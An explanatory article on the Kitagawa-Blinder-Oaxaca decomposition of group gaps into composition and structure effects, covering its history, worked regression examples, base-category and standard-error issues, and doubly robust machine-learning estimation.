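# Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition of machine-learning predictions, compared with Shapley attribution of model change

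## The question and where the method came from

The Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition is a statistical method for explaining why two groups have different average outcomes. It splits the difference into a part that arises because the groups contain different kinds of people and a part that arises because similar people fare differently in the two groups. Labour economists have used it since the 1970s, mostly to study pay gaps, and demographers had a similar method almost twenty years earlier. Researchers now also apply it to machine-learning models, where another family of methods uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the factors that jointly produce it.

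Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, imagine a data scientist who notices that more patients die at her hospital than at another one. Her hospital may admit sicker patients, with more high blood pressure and other known risk factors, or it may treat similar patients less well. Both can be true. Differences in patients and care can also offset each other, so a hospital with sicker patients and better care may have an unremarkable death rate. She wants to know how much each contributes before anyone changes the treatment rules. The same question arises with pay. Men may earn more than women because the two groups differ in experience or occupation, or because employers pay men more for the same experience in the same job.

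### The four averages

A *feature*, which economists call a covariate, is a measured characteristic used as an input, such as a patient's age or a worker's years of schooling. A *population* is the set of people in a group, described here only by how common each combination of features is. A *prediction function* takes one person's features and returns the expected outcome, such as a risk of death or a wage. Each group has its own population and prediction function, written P_A and f_A for group A and P_B and f_B for group B. The expression m(f, P) is the average prediction of function f over population P. The *gap* is the average outcome in A minus the average outcome in B.

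An invented case with a single feature shows how the pieces fit. At Hospital A, 60 percent of patients are high-risk; 10 percent of the high-risk patients die and 2 percent of the others. At Hospital B only 30 percent are high-risk, and the death rates are 8 percent and 1 percent. Weighting each hospital's death rates by its own mix of patients gives 6.8 percent for A and 3.1 percent for B, a gap of 3.7 points. The same arithmetic also works with one hospital's death rates and the other's patients:

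| | A's patients (P_A) | B's patients (P_B) |
|---|---|---|
| **A's care (f_A)** | m(f_A, P_A) = 6.8%, observed | m(f_A, P_B) = 4.4%, crossed |
| **B's care (f_B)** | m(f_B, P_A) = 5.2%, crossed | m(f_B, P_B) = 3.1%, observed |

The hospitals' records contain the two observed averages. The other two, the *crossed averages*, have to be estimated because neither hospital treated the other's patients. With one feature and two risk classes, this takes simple arithmetic (30 percent of 10 plus 70 percent of 2 is 4.4). With dozens of features, the usual procedure, as Quintero and colleagues describe it, is to fit a regression to one group's data and average its predictions over the members of the other group. Most of the later arguments about the method concern how to estimate the crossed averages and which of them to use.

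Moving along the top row of the table changes the patients and keeps the care the same. The death rate falls from 6.8 to 4.4 percent, and those 2.4 points are the *composition effect*, the part of the gap due to different features. Economists also call it the endowment effect or the explained part. Moving down the right-hand column then changes the care and keeps the patients the same, from 4.4 to 3.1 percent. Those 1.3 points are the *structure effect*, also known as the coefficient effect or the unexplained part. (Going round by the other crossed average gives 2.1 and 1.6 points instead, a dependence on the order of switching that economists call path dependence.)

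The terms "explained" and "unexplained" overstate what the method shows. "Explained" means only that measured features account arithmetically for that much of the gap. The unexplained part is everything left over, including the effects of features that nobody recorded. If B's patients smoke less and neither hospital records smoking, B's care will look better than it is.

This question also differs from the one most regression work addresses, which is how outcomes vary among people within one population. Das Gupta's manual for the US Census Bureau, *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (1993), illustrates the difference with poverty. Race may strongly predict whether a person is poor, yet a change in the country's racial makeup between two years may account for hardly any of the change in the poverty rate, because the makeup did not change much. Quintero and colleagues make the same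 point about the popular tools for explaining machine-learning models. Those tools divide the variation within a single population among the features and hold the relation between features and outcome fixed, but a data scientist may be looking for a change in that relation.

### Kitagawa and the difference between two rates

Demographers were the first to face this problem. A country with many old people can have a high death rate even if its people are healthy at every age, so comparing two countries' death rates directly can mislead. Demographers traditionally corrected for this with standardization, in which they chose one population as the standard and recomputed each country's overall rate as if the country had that population's age distribution.

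Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, took this further in 1955 in "Components of a Difference between Two Rates". Standardization yields comparable adjusted rates, but Kitagawa wanted to account for the difference itself. She divided it into a component for the groups' different makeup (the composition effect) and a component for their different rates within each category of age, sex or race (the structure effect). Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, note that she never called her method a decomposition and did not frame it as regression.

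Das Gupta gives the example of the United States, which had 19.435 births per 1,000 people in 1940 and 15.899 in 1988, a fall of 3.536. Combining the 1988 birth rates at each age and sex with the 1940 population gives a crossed average of 16.495. Combining the 1940 birth rates with the 1988 population gives 18.815. An analyst who uses 1940 as the standard throughout will therefore attribute 2.940 of the fall to lower birth rates and 0.620 to the changed population. These add up to 3.560, which is 0.024 more than the actual fall. Some analysts report the discrepancy as an *interaction term*, an amount that arises only when population and rates change together.

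Kitagawa offered versions with and without that third term. To remove it, she weighted the change in rates by the average of the two populations, and the change in population by the average of the two sets of rates. The birth-rate example then gives 2.928 and 0.608, which add up exactly to the total. In a passage that Das Gupta quotes, she explained that she preferred averages because "changes in rates and composition are seldom independent", so when both change during a period, the average over the period is the logical weight. Das Gupta adds a practical reason, which is that the number of interaction terms grows quickly with the number of factors, and four factors already produce eleven.

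The choice hardly matters for birth rates, because lower birth rates account for about five-sixths of the fall either way. Kitagawa's argument also suits a single country changing over time better than a comparison of two hospitals, since neither hospital is changing into the other.

### Oaxaca, Blinder and the wage gap

Kitagawa's method needs features that sort people into categories. Pay depends on many features at once, and some of them, like years of experience, are quantities, so a table with a cell for every combination soon has more cells than workers. In 1973 two economists, Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, published separate papers that solved this problem with regression. Both fitted a separate wage equation to each group, a linear regression in which each feature's coefficient is roughly the price the labour market puts on it. Differences in the groups' features then give the composition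 effect, and differences in their coefficients give the structure effect.

Oaxaca (1973), *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, set out to estimate the average discrimination faced by women workers in the United States. A Princeton working paper with the same title, Oaxaca (1971), came two years earlier. Oaxaca started from the economist Gary Becker's discrimination coefficient and explains the reasoning in a later chapter that draws on the 1973 study. Without discrimination, the ratio of men's pay to women's would equal the ratio of their productivity, and the coefficient measures how far the actual pay ratio exceeds the productivity ratio. In logarithms, the pay gap is the sum of a discrimination term and a difference in productivity. If men and women were perfect substitutes at work, the productivity difference would be zero and the whole gap would be discrimination.

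In the regression version, workers' measured characteristics represent productivity and the difference in coefficients represents discrimination. Oaxaca and Sierminska describe this as an interpretation, and the arithmetic is valid whether or not the interpretation is right.

Blinder (1973), in *Wage Discrimination*, compared white men with black men and with white women, and estimated the wage equations in two forms. The structural form includes variables such as schooling and occupation, which are partly results of a person's earlier circumstances. The reduced form includes only the earlier circumstances. The two forms had very different implications for the pay gaps. One possible reason is that, if employers keep women out of well-paid occupations, an equation that includes occupation counts the resulting loss of pay as composition. Combining both sets of estimates, Blinder attributed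 70 percent of the pay gap between white and black men, and 100 percent of the gap between white men and white women, to discrimination.

Later economists have been warier of such readings. In *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010) describe decompositions as accounting, which can indicate where to look without revealing the mechanism. If occupation accounts for much of the pay gap between men and women, that is a reason to study how men and women end up in different occupations. Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo also point out that every crossed average assumes one side stays the same while the other changes. An analyst who uses non-union pay to estimate what union members would earn without unions assumes that non-union pay would stay the same if unions disappeared, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

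The two 1973 papers do not cite each other as journal articles, and neither cites Kitagawa. Oaxaca and Sierminska report that Blinder and Oaxaca did not know of each other's work or of hers. This seems slightly inconsistent with their report that Blinder thanked Oaxaca in a footnote for comments and cited a conference version of his paper. Blinder did know of a 1968 study by Duncan, which he said used "a decomposition technique which is almost the same as mine". By September 2024 Google Scholar listed 13,333 citations of Oaxaca's paper, 10,557 of Blinder's and about 1,200 of Kitagawa's. Of the 717 uses of the name "Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder" that Oaxaca and Sierminska found, more than 600 date from after 2020.

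Oaxaca and Sierminska worked out how the methods relate, which bears on whether the triple name is apt. When the outcome is yes-or-no and every feature is categorical, a linear regression with a separate indicator for each category has that category's rate as its coefficient. The regression method then reproduces Kitagawa's components exactly, provided both use the same weights. Kitagawa's method is thus a special case of the economists' method, but it has the advantage of needing only the published proportions and rates, not individual records.

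### From wage equations to models

The table of four averages doesn't require wages or linear equations. Oaxaca (2009), in *The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions*, treated the pay gap as only an illustration of techniques with much wider use. Any rule that turns features into a prediction can replace the wage equation, and over the past two decades researchers have used increasingly flexible ones. Koh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, traces this development from nonlinear regressions in the 2000s to gradient boosting and neural networks. Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, estimate the split with double machine learning, a technique that uses flexible models while limiting how much their errors affect the final estimate. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute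 Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) extends the split to general functions by first breaking each function into pieces that add up, like the terms of a linear equation.

The groups being compared have changed as well. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) compares the periods before and after the arrival of GPT models, using both Kitagawa's method and the regression method. The two functions can also be two versions of one model. When a bank retrains its credit model, the average score may move because the applicants changed or because the model did, as in the hospital example. The crossed averages are much easier to get here, since the bank can run the old model on the new applicants. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) applies the same split to a single person whose predicted outcome has changed, on the grounds that existing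 explanation methods assume a fixed model. In *Delta-Audit*, Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) compare versions differently, by subtracting the old model's feature attributions from the new model's. Related work covers drift in a model's predictions (*Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift*, 2021) and changes in its accuracy (*Why did the Model Fail?*, 2022).

The composition effect is harder to divide among features in a flexible model than in the linear wage equation. In a linear equation each feature adds its own term, so the effect is a sum of one amount per feature. In a neural network the effect of one feature can depend on all the others, so there are no separate terms. An analyst can still switch the features from one group's values to the other's one at a time, but the amount assigned to each feature then depends on the order. The Shapley value removes that dependence by averaging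 over every order. Koh uses a related method, the Owen value, which first divides the gap between function and population, then divides the population's share among the features. When function and population are the only factors switched, the averaging gives the same answer as Kitagawa's average weights of 1955. Quintero and colleagues object that the two figures being averaged can have opposite signs, which the average hides.

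## Computing the decomposition with linear regression

A linear regression with years of experience as its only feature predicts pay as an intercept plus a slope times the person's experience. The intercept is the predicted pay of someone with no experience, and the slope, also called the feature's coefficient, is the extra predicted pay for each year. In the invented example below, an analyst has fitted one such equation to each of two groups of workers, with pay in dollars an hour.

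| | Mean experience | Intercept | Slope | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 10 years | 2 | 1.5 | 17 |
| **Group B** | 6 years | 3 | 1 | 9 |

The gap is 8 dollars. The analyst takes B as the reference group, which means keeping B's equation fixed while switching the populations, and proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a regression to each group separately.
2. Take the mean of each feature in each group.
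3. Put A's means into B's equation. This gives the crossed average m(f_B, P_A), which is 3 + 1 × 10 = 13. A's workers would earn 13 dollars on average if B's equation set their pay.
4. Subtract. The composition effect is 13 − 9 = 4, and the structure effect is 17 − 13 = 4.

(With A's equation as the reference, the same data give 6 and 2.)

The procedure can work from means alone because the equation is linear. The average prediction for A's workers equals the prediction for a worker with A's mean experience. Ordinary least squares, the usual way of fitting the line, also makes the errors average to zero within the group used to fit it. Each group's average prediction therefore equals its average outcome, and the two effects add up exactly to the gap.

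Writing out the subtractions gives the textbook formulas. For the composition effect, B's intercept appears in both averages and cancels:

composition = m(f_B, P_A) − m(f_B, P_B) = (mean_A − mean_B) × slope_B

For the structure effect, the population is A's in both averages, so only the equations differ:

structure = m(f_A, P_A) − m(f_B, P_A) = (intercept_A − intercept_B) + mean_A × (slope_A − slope_B)

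In the example, the composition effect is (10 − 6) × 1 = 4. The structure effect is (2 − 3) + 10 × (1.5 − 1) = −1 + 5 = 4. The intercept in A's equation is a dollar lower than in B's, but each year of experience adds 50 cents more, which comes to 5 dollars over ten years.

Popli (2022) points out in *Decompositions* that an analyst who wants only the two totals can skip one of the regressions. The composition effect requires only the reference group's equation, and subtracting the composition effect from the gap gives the structure effect.

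### One term for each feature

With several features, the composition effect is the sum over features of (mean_A − mean_B) × slope_B, and the structure effect is the intercept difference plus the sum over features of mean_A × (slope_A − slope_B). Economists call this feature-by-feature breakdown a detailed decomposition.

The composition terms don't depend on the order in which the analyst switches the features. If a year of schooling adds 2 dollars to pay at every level of experience, then changing the group's mean schooling moves average pay by the same amount before and after a change in experience. Fortin and colleagues warn that this holds only when all the features are in the regression together. Each slope depends on what else the equation includes, so an analyst who adds features one at a time over a series of decompositions will get results that depend on their order.

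Giesecke and Jann (2024), in *The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition*, work through an example by hand, using data on 2,642 men and 2,820 women aged 25 to 55 from a 2015 German household survey. The outcome is the logarithm of hourly pay, and the gap of 0.232 means that men's typical pay was about 26 percent higher than women's. The features are years of schooling and years of full-time work. They take the men's equation as the reference, so they multiply each feature's difference in means by its coefficient in that equation.

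The composition effect is 0.135, or 58 percent of the gap, and the structure effect is 0.097. Experience contributes 0.159 to the composition effect, since the men had worked full-time for 17.3 years on average and the women for 9.6. Schooling contributes −0.024 because the women had slightly more schooling than the men (12.7 years against 12.5). Without that advantage, the pay gap would have been larger.

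The experience figure is the sum of two terms, because the regression includes both experience and its square so that the benefit of each additional year can shrink. The linear term contributes 0.336 and the squared term −0.178. Neither means much alone, so the analyst should report the sum. The squared term also needs its own mean, which can't be calculated from average experience alone. The men's average of squared experience is 387, while the square of their average experience is only 300.

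### The omitted category

Many features are categories, such as occupation, region or level of education. A regression handles a category with an indicator (or dummy) variable, which is 1 for people in the category and 0 for everyone else. The analyst has to leave out one category, called the *base*, because a full set of indicators duplicates the intercept. If every worker is either urban or rural, for example, the two indicators always add up to 1, and infinitely many combinations of coefficients would fit equally well. With one category omitted, the intercept is the average pay in the base, and the coefficients of the other categories measure how far their average pay differs from it.

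Any category can serve as the base, since the predictions come out the same. The detailed decomposition does not. Another invented example has location as its only feature:

| | Urban share | Rural pay | Urban pay | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 0.7 | 10 | 14 | 12.8 |
| **Group B** | 0.4 | 9 | 11 | 9.8 |

The gap is 3.0. With B as the reference group, the composition effect is (0.7 − 0.4) × 2 = 0.6, because urban workers in B earn 2 dollars more than rural ones. The structure effect is the remaining 2.4. An analyst may then ask how much of the 2.4 comes from location and how much from the intercept, which economists often interpret as the effect of belonging to one group or the other.

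With rural as the base, the intercepts are 10 and 9, so their difference contributes 1.0. The urban coefficients are 4 and 2, so location contributes 0.7 × (4 − 2) = 1.4. With urban as the base, the intercepts are 14 and 11, so their difference contributes 3.0. The rural coefficients are −4 and −2, so location contributes 0.3 × (−4 + 2) = −0.6. The total is 2.4 in both cases, but different returns to location appear to widen the gap when rural is the base and narrow it when urban is, even though the data and predictions are the same.

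The composition effect mostly avoids this problem. Oaxaca and Ransom (1999), in *Identification in Detailed Wage Decompositions*, showed that a categorical feature's total contribution to the composition effect does not depend on the base, though the contributions of its individual categories still do if there are three or more. In American data analysed by Fortin and colleagues, women's under-representation in manufacturing seems to matter almost three times as much when the base is education and health as when it is the primary sector, construction and transport. Industry as a whole contributes 0.017 with either base.

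Economists disagree about whether a feature with only two categories causes trouble. Fortin and colleagues, citing Blinder and a later paper by Oaxaca, say it doesn't, and Popli repeats this. Yun (2003), in *A Simple Solution to the Identification Problem in Detailed Wage Decompositions*, says that one such feature is enough, and the urban and rural figures show that this is correct.

The effect in real data can be large. Gardeazabal and Ugidos (2002) studied 164,270 Spanish workers in five education groups. The contribution of primary education to the structure effect ranged from −10.9 percent to 3.2 percent, depending on which of the other groups they left out.

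Numerical features have a similar problem if their zero point is set by convention. Suppose that everyone in the first example started work at 20, and that the analyst uses age instead of experience. The mean ages are 30 and 26, the slopes stay at 1.5 and 1, and the intercepts (now predicted pay at age 0) fall to −28 and −17. The composition and structure effects are both still 4, but the structure effect now consists of −11 from the intercepts and 15 from age, instead of −1 from the intercepts and 5 from experience. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, gives the general rule that adding a constant to a feature moves that constant times the slope difference (here 20 × 0.5 = 10) from the intercept to the feature. Jann concludes that a feature's contribution to the structure effect is meaningful only if the feature has a natural zero. Years of experience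 have one, but test scores don't. Changing units, such as from years to months, doesn't affect the contributions, because the slope shrinks in proportion as the feature's values grow.

### Yun's normalisation and the case against it

Yun proposes running the decomposition with each category as the base in turn and averaging the results. In the location example, the average of 1.4 and −0.6 is 0.4, and the remaining 2.0 goes to the intercepts.

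Yun also showed that one regression per group is enough. The analyst fits the equation with any base category, sets that category's coefficient to 0, and takes the unweighted average of all the category coefficients. The analyst then subtracts this average from each coefficient and adds it to the intercept, which leaves every prediction unchanged. With rural as the base, A's coefficients are 0 and 4, with an average of 2, so the normalised intercept is 12 and the coefficients are −2 and 2. B's normalised intercept is 10 and its coefficients are −1 and 1. The intercept difference is 2, and location contributes 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 1 = 0.4, as before. Gardeazabal and Ugidos reached the same result by requiring the category coefficients to add up to zero.

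This removes the dependence on the base, but the result still depends on a choice by the analyst. In the example, A's rural workers earn 1 dollar more than B's, and A's urban workers earn 3 dollars more. Under all these schemes, the intercept difference is a weighted average of 1 and 3, and location's contribution is the rest of the 2.4. A rural base puts all the weight on the 1, an urban base puts it all on the 3, and Yun's method weights them equally. The analyst could also weight the categories by their shares of all workers. If the groups are equally large, those shares are 45 percent rural and 55 percent urban, and location's contribution is 0.3. With A's own shares, it is exactly zero. The contribution can be anything between −0.6 and 1.4, and more data would not narrow the range, since all of these versions make the same predictions.

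Yun prefers equal weights. Giesecke and Jann (2024), in *Index problem & transformation problem*, think weighting by category frequency is probably better, because with equal weights a small category can have a large influence. If each group's coefficients are centred using that group's own shares, a categorical feature's contributions to the composition and structure effects always cancel (in the example, 0.6 and −0.6), which makes the result useless.

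Their German example illustrates this. They weighted the survey to represent the population and entered education as four levels, which gives a structure effect of 0.100. Education contributes 0.092 of it if the base is the lowest level and 0.031 if the base is intermediate vocational education, the largest group. The normalised contribution, which averages the results from all four bases, is −0.026, the opposite sign to both. Most of the difference comes from the intermediate general level. It contains about 7 percent of respondents, but education's contribution is −0.178 with that level as the base, and this result gets a quarter of the weight in the average.

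Fortin and colleagues object that coefficients forced to add up to zero may have no simple interpretation. Such coefficients cannot show, for example, that one group earns more at every level of education. The location example has the same problem, because its normalised rural term of −0.3 looks like an advantage for B's rural workers, although A's rural workers earn more. *A new outlook on identification in detailed wage decompositions* also finds important drawbacks in Gardeazabal and Ugidos's version, and attributes the whole problem to a misreading of the indicator coefficients.

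The two sides also disagree about which practice makes studies easier to compare. Gardeazabal and Ugidos recommend normalisation because different studies leave out different categories. Fortin and colleagues reply that the normalised figures depend on the sample, and that studies can agree on a meaningful base, such as high-school graduates. In practice, researchers may use whichever method their software offers. Jann's command for the statistics program Stata offers the equal-weight normalisation, and *The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition in Stata* (Jann, 2025) still listed the alternatives as features to add.

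Fortin and colleagues, building on work by Horrace and Oaxaca, suggest a way of reporting the result that avoids choosing a base category. The analyst computes the whole structure effect within each category and weights it by the category's share of the group that is not the reference. In the example, rural workers account for 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and urban workers for 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, which add up to 2.4 whatever the base. These figures show where the unequal pay occurs, but not how much of it is "due to location". The range from −0.6 to 1.4 suggests that this second question has no answer.

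### Standard errors

The means and coefficients usually come from samples, so another sample of workers would give a somewhat different split. A standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to the next. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a small structure effect is more than chance. In the American data of Fortin and colleagues, the structure effect is 0.036 with a standard error of 0.019, so the usual 5 percent test can't distinguish it from zero. Jann complained in 2008 that most studies published their decompositions without standard errors.

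The composition effect is a product of two estimates, a difference in means and a slope, and both add uncertainty. If the two groups are independent samples, its variance (the square of the standard error) is approximately

(mean_A − mean_B)² × Var(slope_B) + slope_B² × [Var(mean_A) + Var(mean_B)]

Suppose that in the wage example the standard errors are 0.1 for B's slope and 0.3 and 0.4 for the two means. The first term is 16 × 0.01 = 0.16 and the second is 1 × (0.09 + 0.16) = 0.25. The variance is 0.41 and the standard error 0.64, so a 95 percent confidence interval for the composition effect of 4 runs from about 2.7 to 5.3. (The exact formula has a third term, the product of the two variances. Here it is 0.0025, and it shrinks so quickly in larger samples that analysts drop it.)

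The structure effect works the same way. Its variance has a part for the uncertain equations, which is the sum over the two regressions of

Var(intercept) + 2 × mean_A × Cov(intercept, slope) + mean_A² × Var(slope)

and a part for the uncertain mean, (slope_A − slope_B)² × Var(mean_A). The covariance matters because a line that comes out too steep usually has an intercept that is too low, and the two errors partly offset each other.

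The first published formulas, from 1998, treated the means as known. That is reasonable in an experiment where the researcher sets the values of the features, but not in a survey. Giesecke and Jann computed the standard errors for their first German example in three ways:

| | Estimate | Means treated as known | Means treated as estimated | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition effect | 0.135 | 0.0077 | 0.0111 | 0.0116 |
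| Schooling's part of it | −0.024 | 0.0008 | 0.0069 | 0.0067 |
| Structure effect | 0.097 | 0.0135 | 0.0136 | 0.0150 |

Treating the means as known hardly changes the apparent precision of the structure effect, but it makes schooling's contribution look about nine times as precise as it is. Men and women differ by only a quarter of a year of schooling on average, and the slope is multiplied by that difference, so uncertainty in the slope adds little to the uncertainty in the contribution. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from estimating the difference in means, which is ignored when the means are treated as known.

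The last column gives bootstrap standard errors, which come from resampling the data instead of from the formula. The computer draws a new sample of the same size from each group, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits both regressions, recomputes the means and repeats the decomposition. The standard deviation of the results over many draws is the standard error. Giesecke and Jann used only 100 draws, so the bootstrap figures are a little noisy, and their small differences from the formula's results are no cause for concern.

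The formulas assume that the two groups are independent and that the linear equation is correct. A survey that samples whole households breaks the first assumption, because husbands and wives end up in opposite groups. The bootstrap can account for this by resampling households instead of individuals. Another option is the delta method, which uses the variances and covariances of all the means and coefficients to calculate how errors in them affect the result. When the groups are independent, it gives the same answer as the formulas above. Jann's newer Stata command uses influence functions, which measure how much each person's data changes an estimate, and it can handle complicated survey designs.

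None of these methods accounts for the choice of base category, which can affect whether a result looks statistically significant. In the German data with four levels of education, education's contribution to the structure effect has a 95 percent interval from −0.054 to 0.237 when the lowest level is the base. With intermediate vocational education as the base, the interval is 0.001 to 0.061, which just excludes zero.

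## Replacing the regressions with machine-learning models

An analyst who replaces the wage equations with machine-learning models must first decide whether to explain a gap in predictions or a gap in outcomes. The two gaps are equal when each group has its own least-squares equation, but they can be very different when a single model scores everybody.

### One model or two

Suppose a company predicts pay with one model that doesn't take group membership as an input. Two workers with the same features get the same prediction whichever group they belong to. f_A and f_B are then the same function f, so the whole score gap, m(f, P_A) − m(f, P_B), is a composition effect. The structure effect is zero by construction, so it isn't evidence that similar workers earn similar pay.

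Any such difference in pay ends up in the residuals, which are actual outcomes minus predictions:

outcome gap = score gap + (mean residual in A − mean residual in B)

In the wage example, B's equation predicts an average of 13 dollars for A's workers and 9 for B's, a score gap of 4. A's workers actually earn 17 on average, so their mean residual is 4, while B's is zero. The score gap is the composition effect from before, and the difference in mean residuals is the structure effect, with B as the reference group. An analyst who looked only at the scores would miss half of the 8-dollar outcome gap.

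Developers usually train a deployed model on both groups together. For each combination of features, the model learns roughly the average outcome of everyone with that combination, so its predictions lie between the two groups' functions. This can hide a structure effect. If a feature is common among women and rare among men, the model can learn part of the pay difference through that feature, and that part then appears in the predictions instead of the residuals.

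A model that takes group membership as an input gives two functions, one with that input fixed at A and one with it fixed at B. Fitting a separate model to each group also gives two functions. In both cases the gap can have an explained and an unexplained part, and the analyst needs a crossed average to separate them.

### Fitting with cross-fitting

Two shortcuts from linear regression don't carry over to machine-learning models. The analyst can't get a group's average prediction by putting its mean features into the function, because the two generally differ when the function is curved. The analyst also can't assume that the fitted function's average over its own group equals the group's average outcome, because these may differ too. Quintero and colleagues therefore take the two observed averages from the data and use the model only to average one group's function over the other group's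 members, so the parts still add up to the gap.

With B as the reference group, the steps are:

1. Divide each group at random into, say, five parts.
2. Set one part of each group aside, and fit f_B to B's members in the other four.
3. Predict the outcomes of A's members in the part set aside.
4. Repeat for the other parts, then average the predictions over all of A. This gives m(f_B, P_A).
5. Subtract as in the linear case to get the composition and structure effects.

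Rotating through the parts is called *cross-fitting*. It is needed even though f_B is never trained on A's outcomes, because the correction described below also uses B's residuals. A flexible model can nearly memorise its training data, which would make its residuals on those data close to zero however badly it predicted for new people.

### Why the plain average is biased

To predict well from limited data, most machine-learning methods use *regularisation*, which makes them fit the data less closely than they could. The lasso, for instance, is a form of linear regression that shrinks some coefficients to zero, as IZA World of Labor's *Machine learning for causal inference in economics* explains. Regularisation makes the fitted function less erratic but also biased.

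In the hospital example, Hospital B's death rates are 8 percent for high-risk patients and 1 percent for the others, averaging 3.1 percent. Suppose a regularised model pulls both rates toward that average and predicts 6.6 and 1.6 percent. The predictions for B's own patients still average 3.1 percent, so the model looks unbiased. But 60 percent of A's patients are high-risk, so the predictions for A's patients average 4.6 percent instead of the correct 5.2. The composition effect therefore falls from 2.1 points to 1.5, and the structure effect rises from 1.6 to 2.2. The model's errors cancel in the population used to fit it, but not in one with a different mix of patients.

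A larger sample reduces this bias, but often more slowly than it reduces the standard error. Quadrupling the sample halves the standard error of an average, but if the model's error shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, the bias falls by only about 30 percent. The bias then grows relative to the standard error, and the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. *Decomposing Inequalities using Machine Learning and Overcoming Common Support Issues* (Flachaire and Picard, 2025) advises against the plain average for this reason.

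### The doubly robust correction

The remedy is to estimate the model's error in B, where the outcomes are known, and adjust it for A's mix of features. Write E_A and E_B for averages over the two groups, X for a person's features and Y for the outcome. The corrected crossed average is

m(f_B, P_A) = E_A[f_B(X)] + E_B[w(X) (Y − f_B(X))]

The weight w(X) is the *density ratio* p_A/p_B, which measures how common a combination of features is in A relative to B. High-risk patients make up 60 percent of A and 30 percent of B, so their weight is 2. The other patients make up 40 percent of A and 70 percent of B, so their weight is 0.57. The model's average residuals are 8 − 6.6 = 1.4 points for high-risk patients and 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 for the others. The correction is therefore 0.3 × 2 × 1.4 + 0.7 × 0.57 × (−0.6) = 0.6, and adding it to 4.6 gives the correct 5.2.

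This formula is *doubly robust*, meaning that its estimate is consistent (it approaches the true crossed average as the sample grows) if either f_B or the weights are correct. If f_B is correct, the residuals average zero at every combination of features, so the correction averages zero even if the weights are wrong. If the weights are correct, they make B's residuals representative of A's population, so the correction removes whatever error f_B makes.

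When both are wrong, the error that remains is

E_B[(true w − estimated w) × (true f_B − estimated f_B)]

Suppose the analyst estimates the weights as 1.5 and 0.79 instead of 2 and 0.57. The correction is then only 0.3, and the crossed average is 4.9, which removes half of the bias. Because the errors in the outcome model and the weights multiply, halving both would cut the remaining bias to a quarter. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) shows that confidence intervals are valid in large samples if, among other conditions, the product of the two typical errors shrinks faster than one over the square root of the sample size. A good outcome model can thus make up for weights that improve slowly, and vice versa.

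The standard error needs no refitting. For the composition effect, the variance is approximately

Var_A[f_B(X)] / n_A + Var_B[w(X) (Y − f_B(X)) − Y] / n_B

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people in the two groups. A bootstrap that refitted a neural network a thousand times would be much more expensive.

*Double machine learning*, which Chernozhukov and colleagues set out in 2018, combines cross-fitting with Neyman-orthogonal formulas, in which small errors in the fitted functions have no first-order effect on the estimate. *Double Machine Learning for Static Panel Data with Instrumental Variables* (2026) gives this property as the reason such formulas reduce regularisation bias. Of two formulas for the same quantity, one can be orthogonal and the other not. In a regression example in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025), adjusting both the outcome and the variable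 of interest for the control variables gives an orthogonal formula, but adjusting only the outcome does not.

Flachaire and Picard compared two doubly robust decomposition formulas, one with residuals from each group's own function and one with residuals from a single function fitted to everyone. When one group's function is the reference, only the formula with separate functions is orthogonal. In 200 simulations with gradient boosting, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees, the single-function formula's bias shrank too slowly, and its confidence intervals contained the true value less often than they should have. Double robustness alone therefore doesn't guarantee reliable estimates or confidence intervals when the functions come from machine learning.

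### Estimating the weights

Estimating two densities over dozens of features and dividing one by the other would be very unreliable. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict which group a person comes from. If it gives a probability q that someone with features x belongs to A, then

w(x) = q / (1 − q) × n_B / n_A

If the hospitals are the same size, two-thirds of all high-risk patients are in A. The odds that a high-risk patient is in A are 2 to 1, which gives the weight of 2 from before.

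These probabilities have to be accurate near 1, because a change from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the odds from 49 to 99 and so roughly doubles the weight. The analyst can calibrate the classifier by adjusting its probabilities on separate data until they match the observed frequencies. The analyst can also skip the classifier and choose the function w that minimises E_B[w(X)²] − 2E_A[w(X)], whose minimiser is the true density ratio. The type of model also matters. *Model Averaging and Double Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of job-market programmes in which Goller and colleagues found random forests unsuitable for estimating such probabilities.

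### Switching a population in stages

The doubly robust formula switches a whole population at once, but an analyst may want to switch only part of it. If education influences occupation and both influence pay, one might estimate what women would earn on average with their own education and their own pay function, but with men's occupations at each level of education. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues do this with nested regressions:

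1. Among women, fit pay to education and occupation.
2. Use that function to predict pay for the men, and among the men fit those predictions to education alone. This gives the pay that women could expect at each level of education if they had men's occupations.
3. Average the result over women's education.

Each of the two regressions has its own weighted correction. The estimate is *multiply robust*, meaning that it remains consistent if either the regression or the weights are correct at each stage.

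They compared regression alone, reweighting alone and the combination in 1,000 simulated datasets. When they left necessary squared terms out of one model, the method that relied on it had much larger errors, while the combination did as well as the method with the correct model. When they left the terms out of both models, the combination was only about as good as the better of the other two methods, and clearly worse than with correct models. With neural networks and gradient boosting, the combination's error was generally equal to or lower than that of either method alone. The combination also did better than either method alone in a second experiment, where the lasso models had the correct form, likely because each method alone leaves regularisation bias uncorrected.

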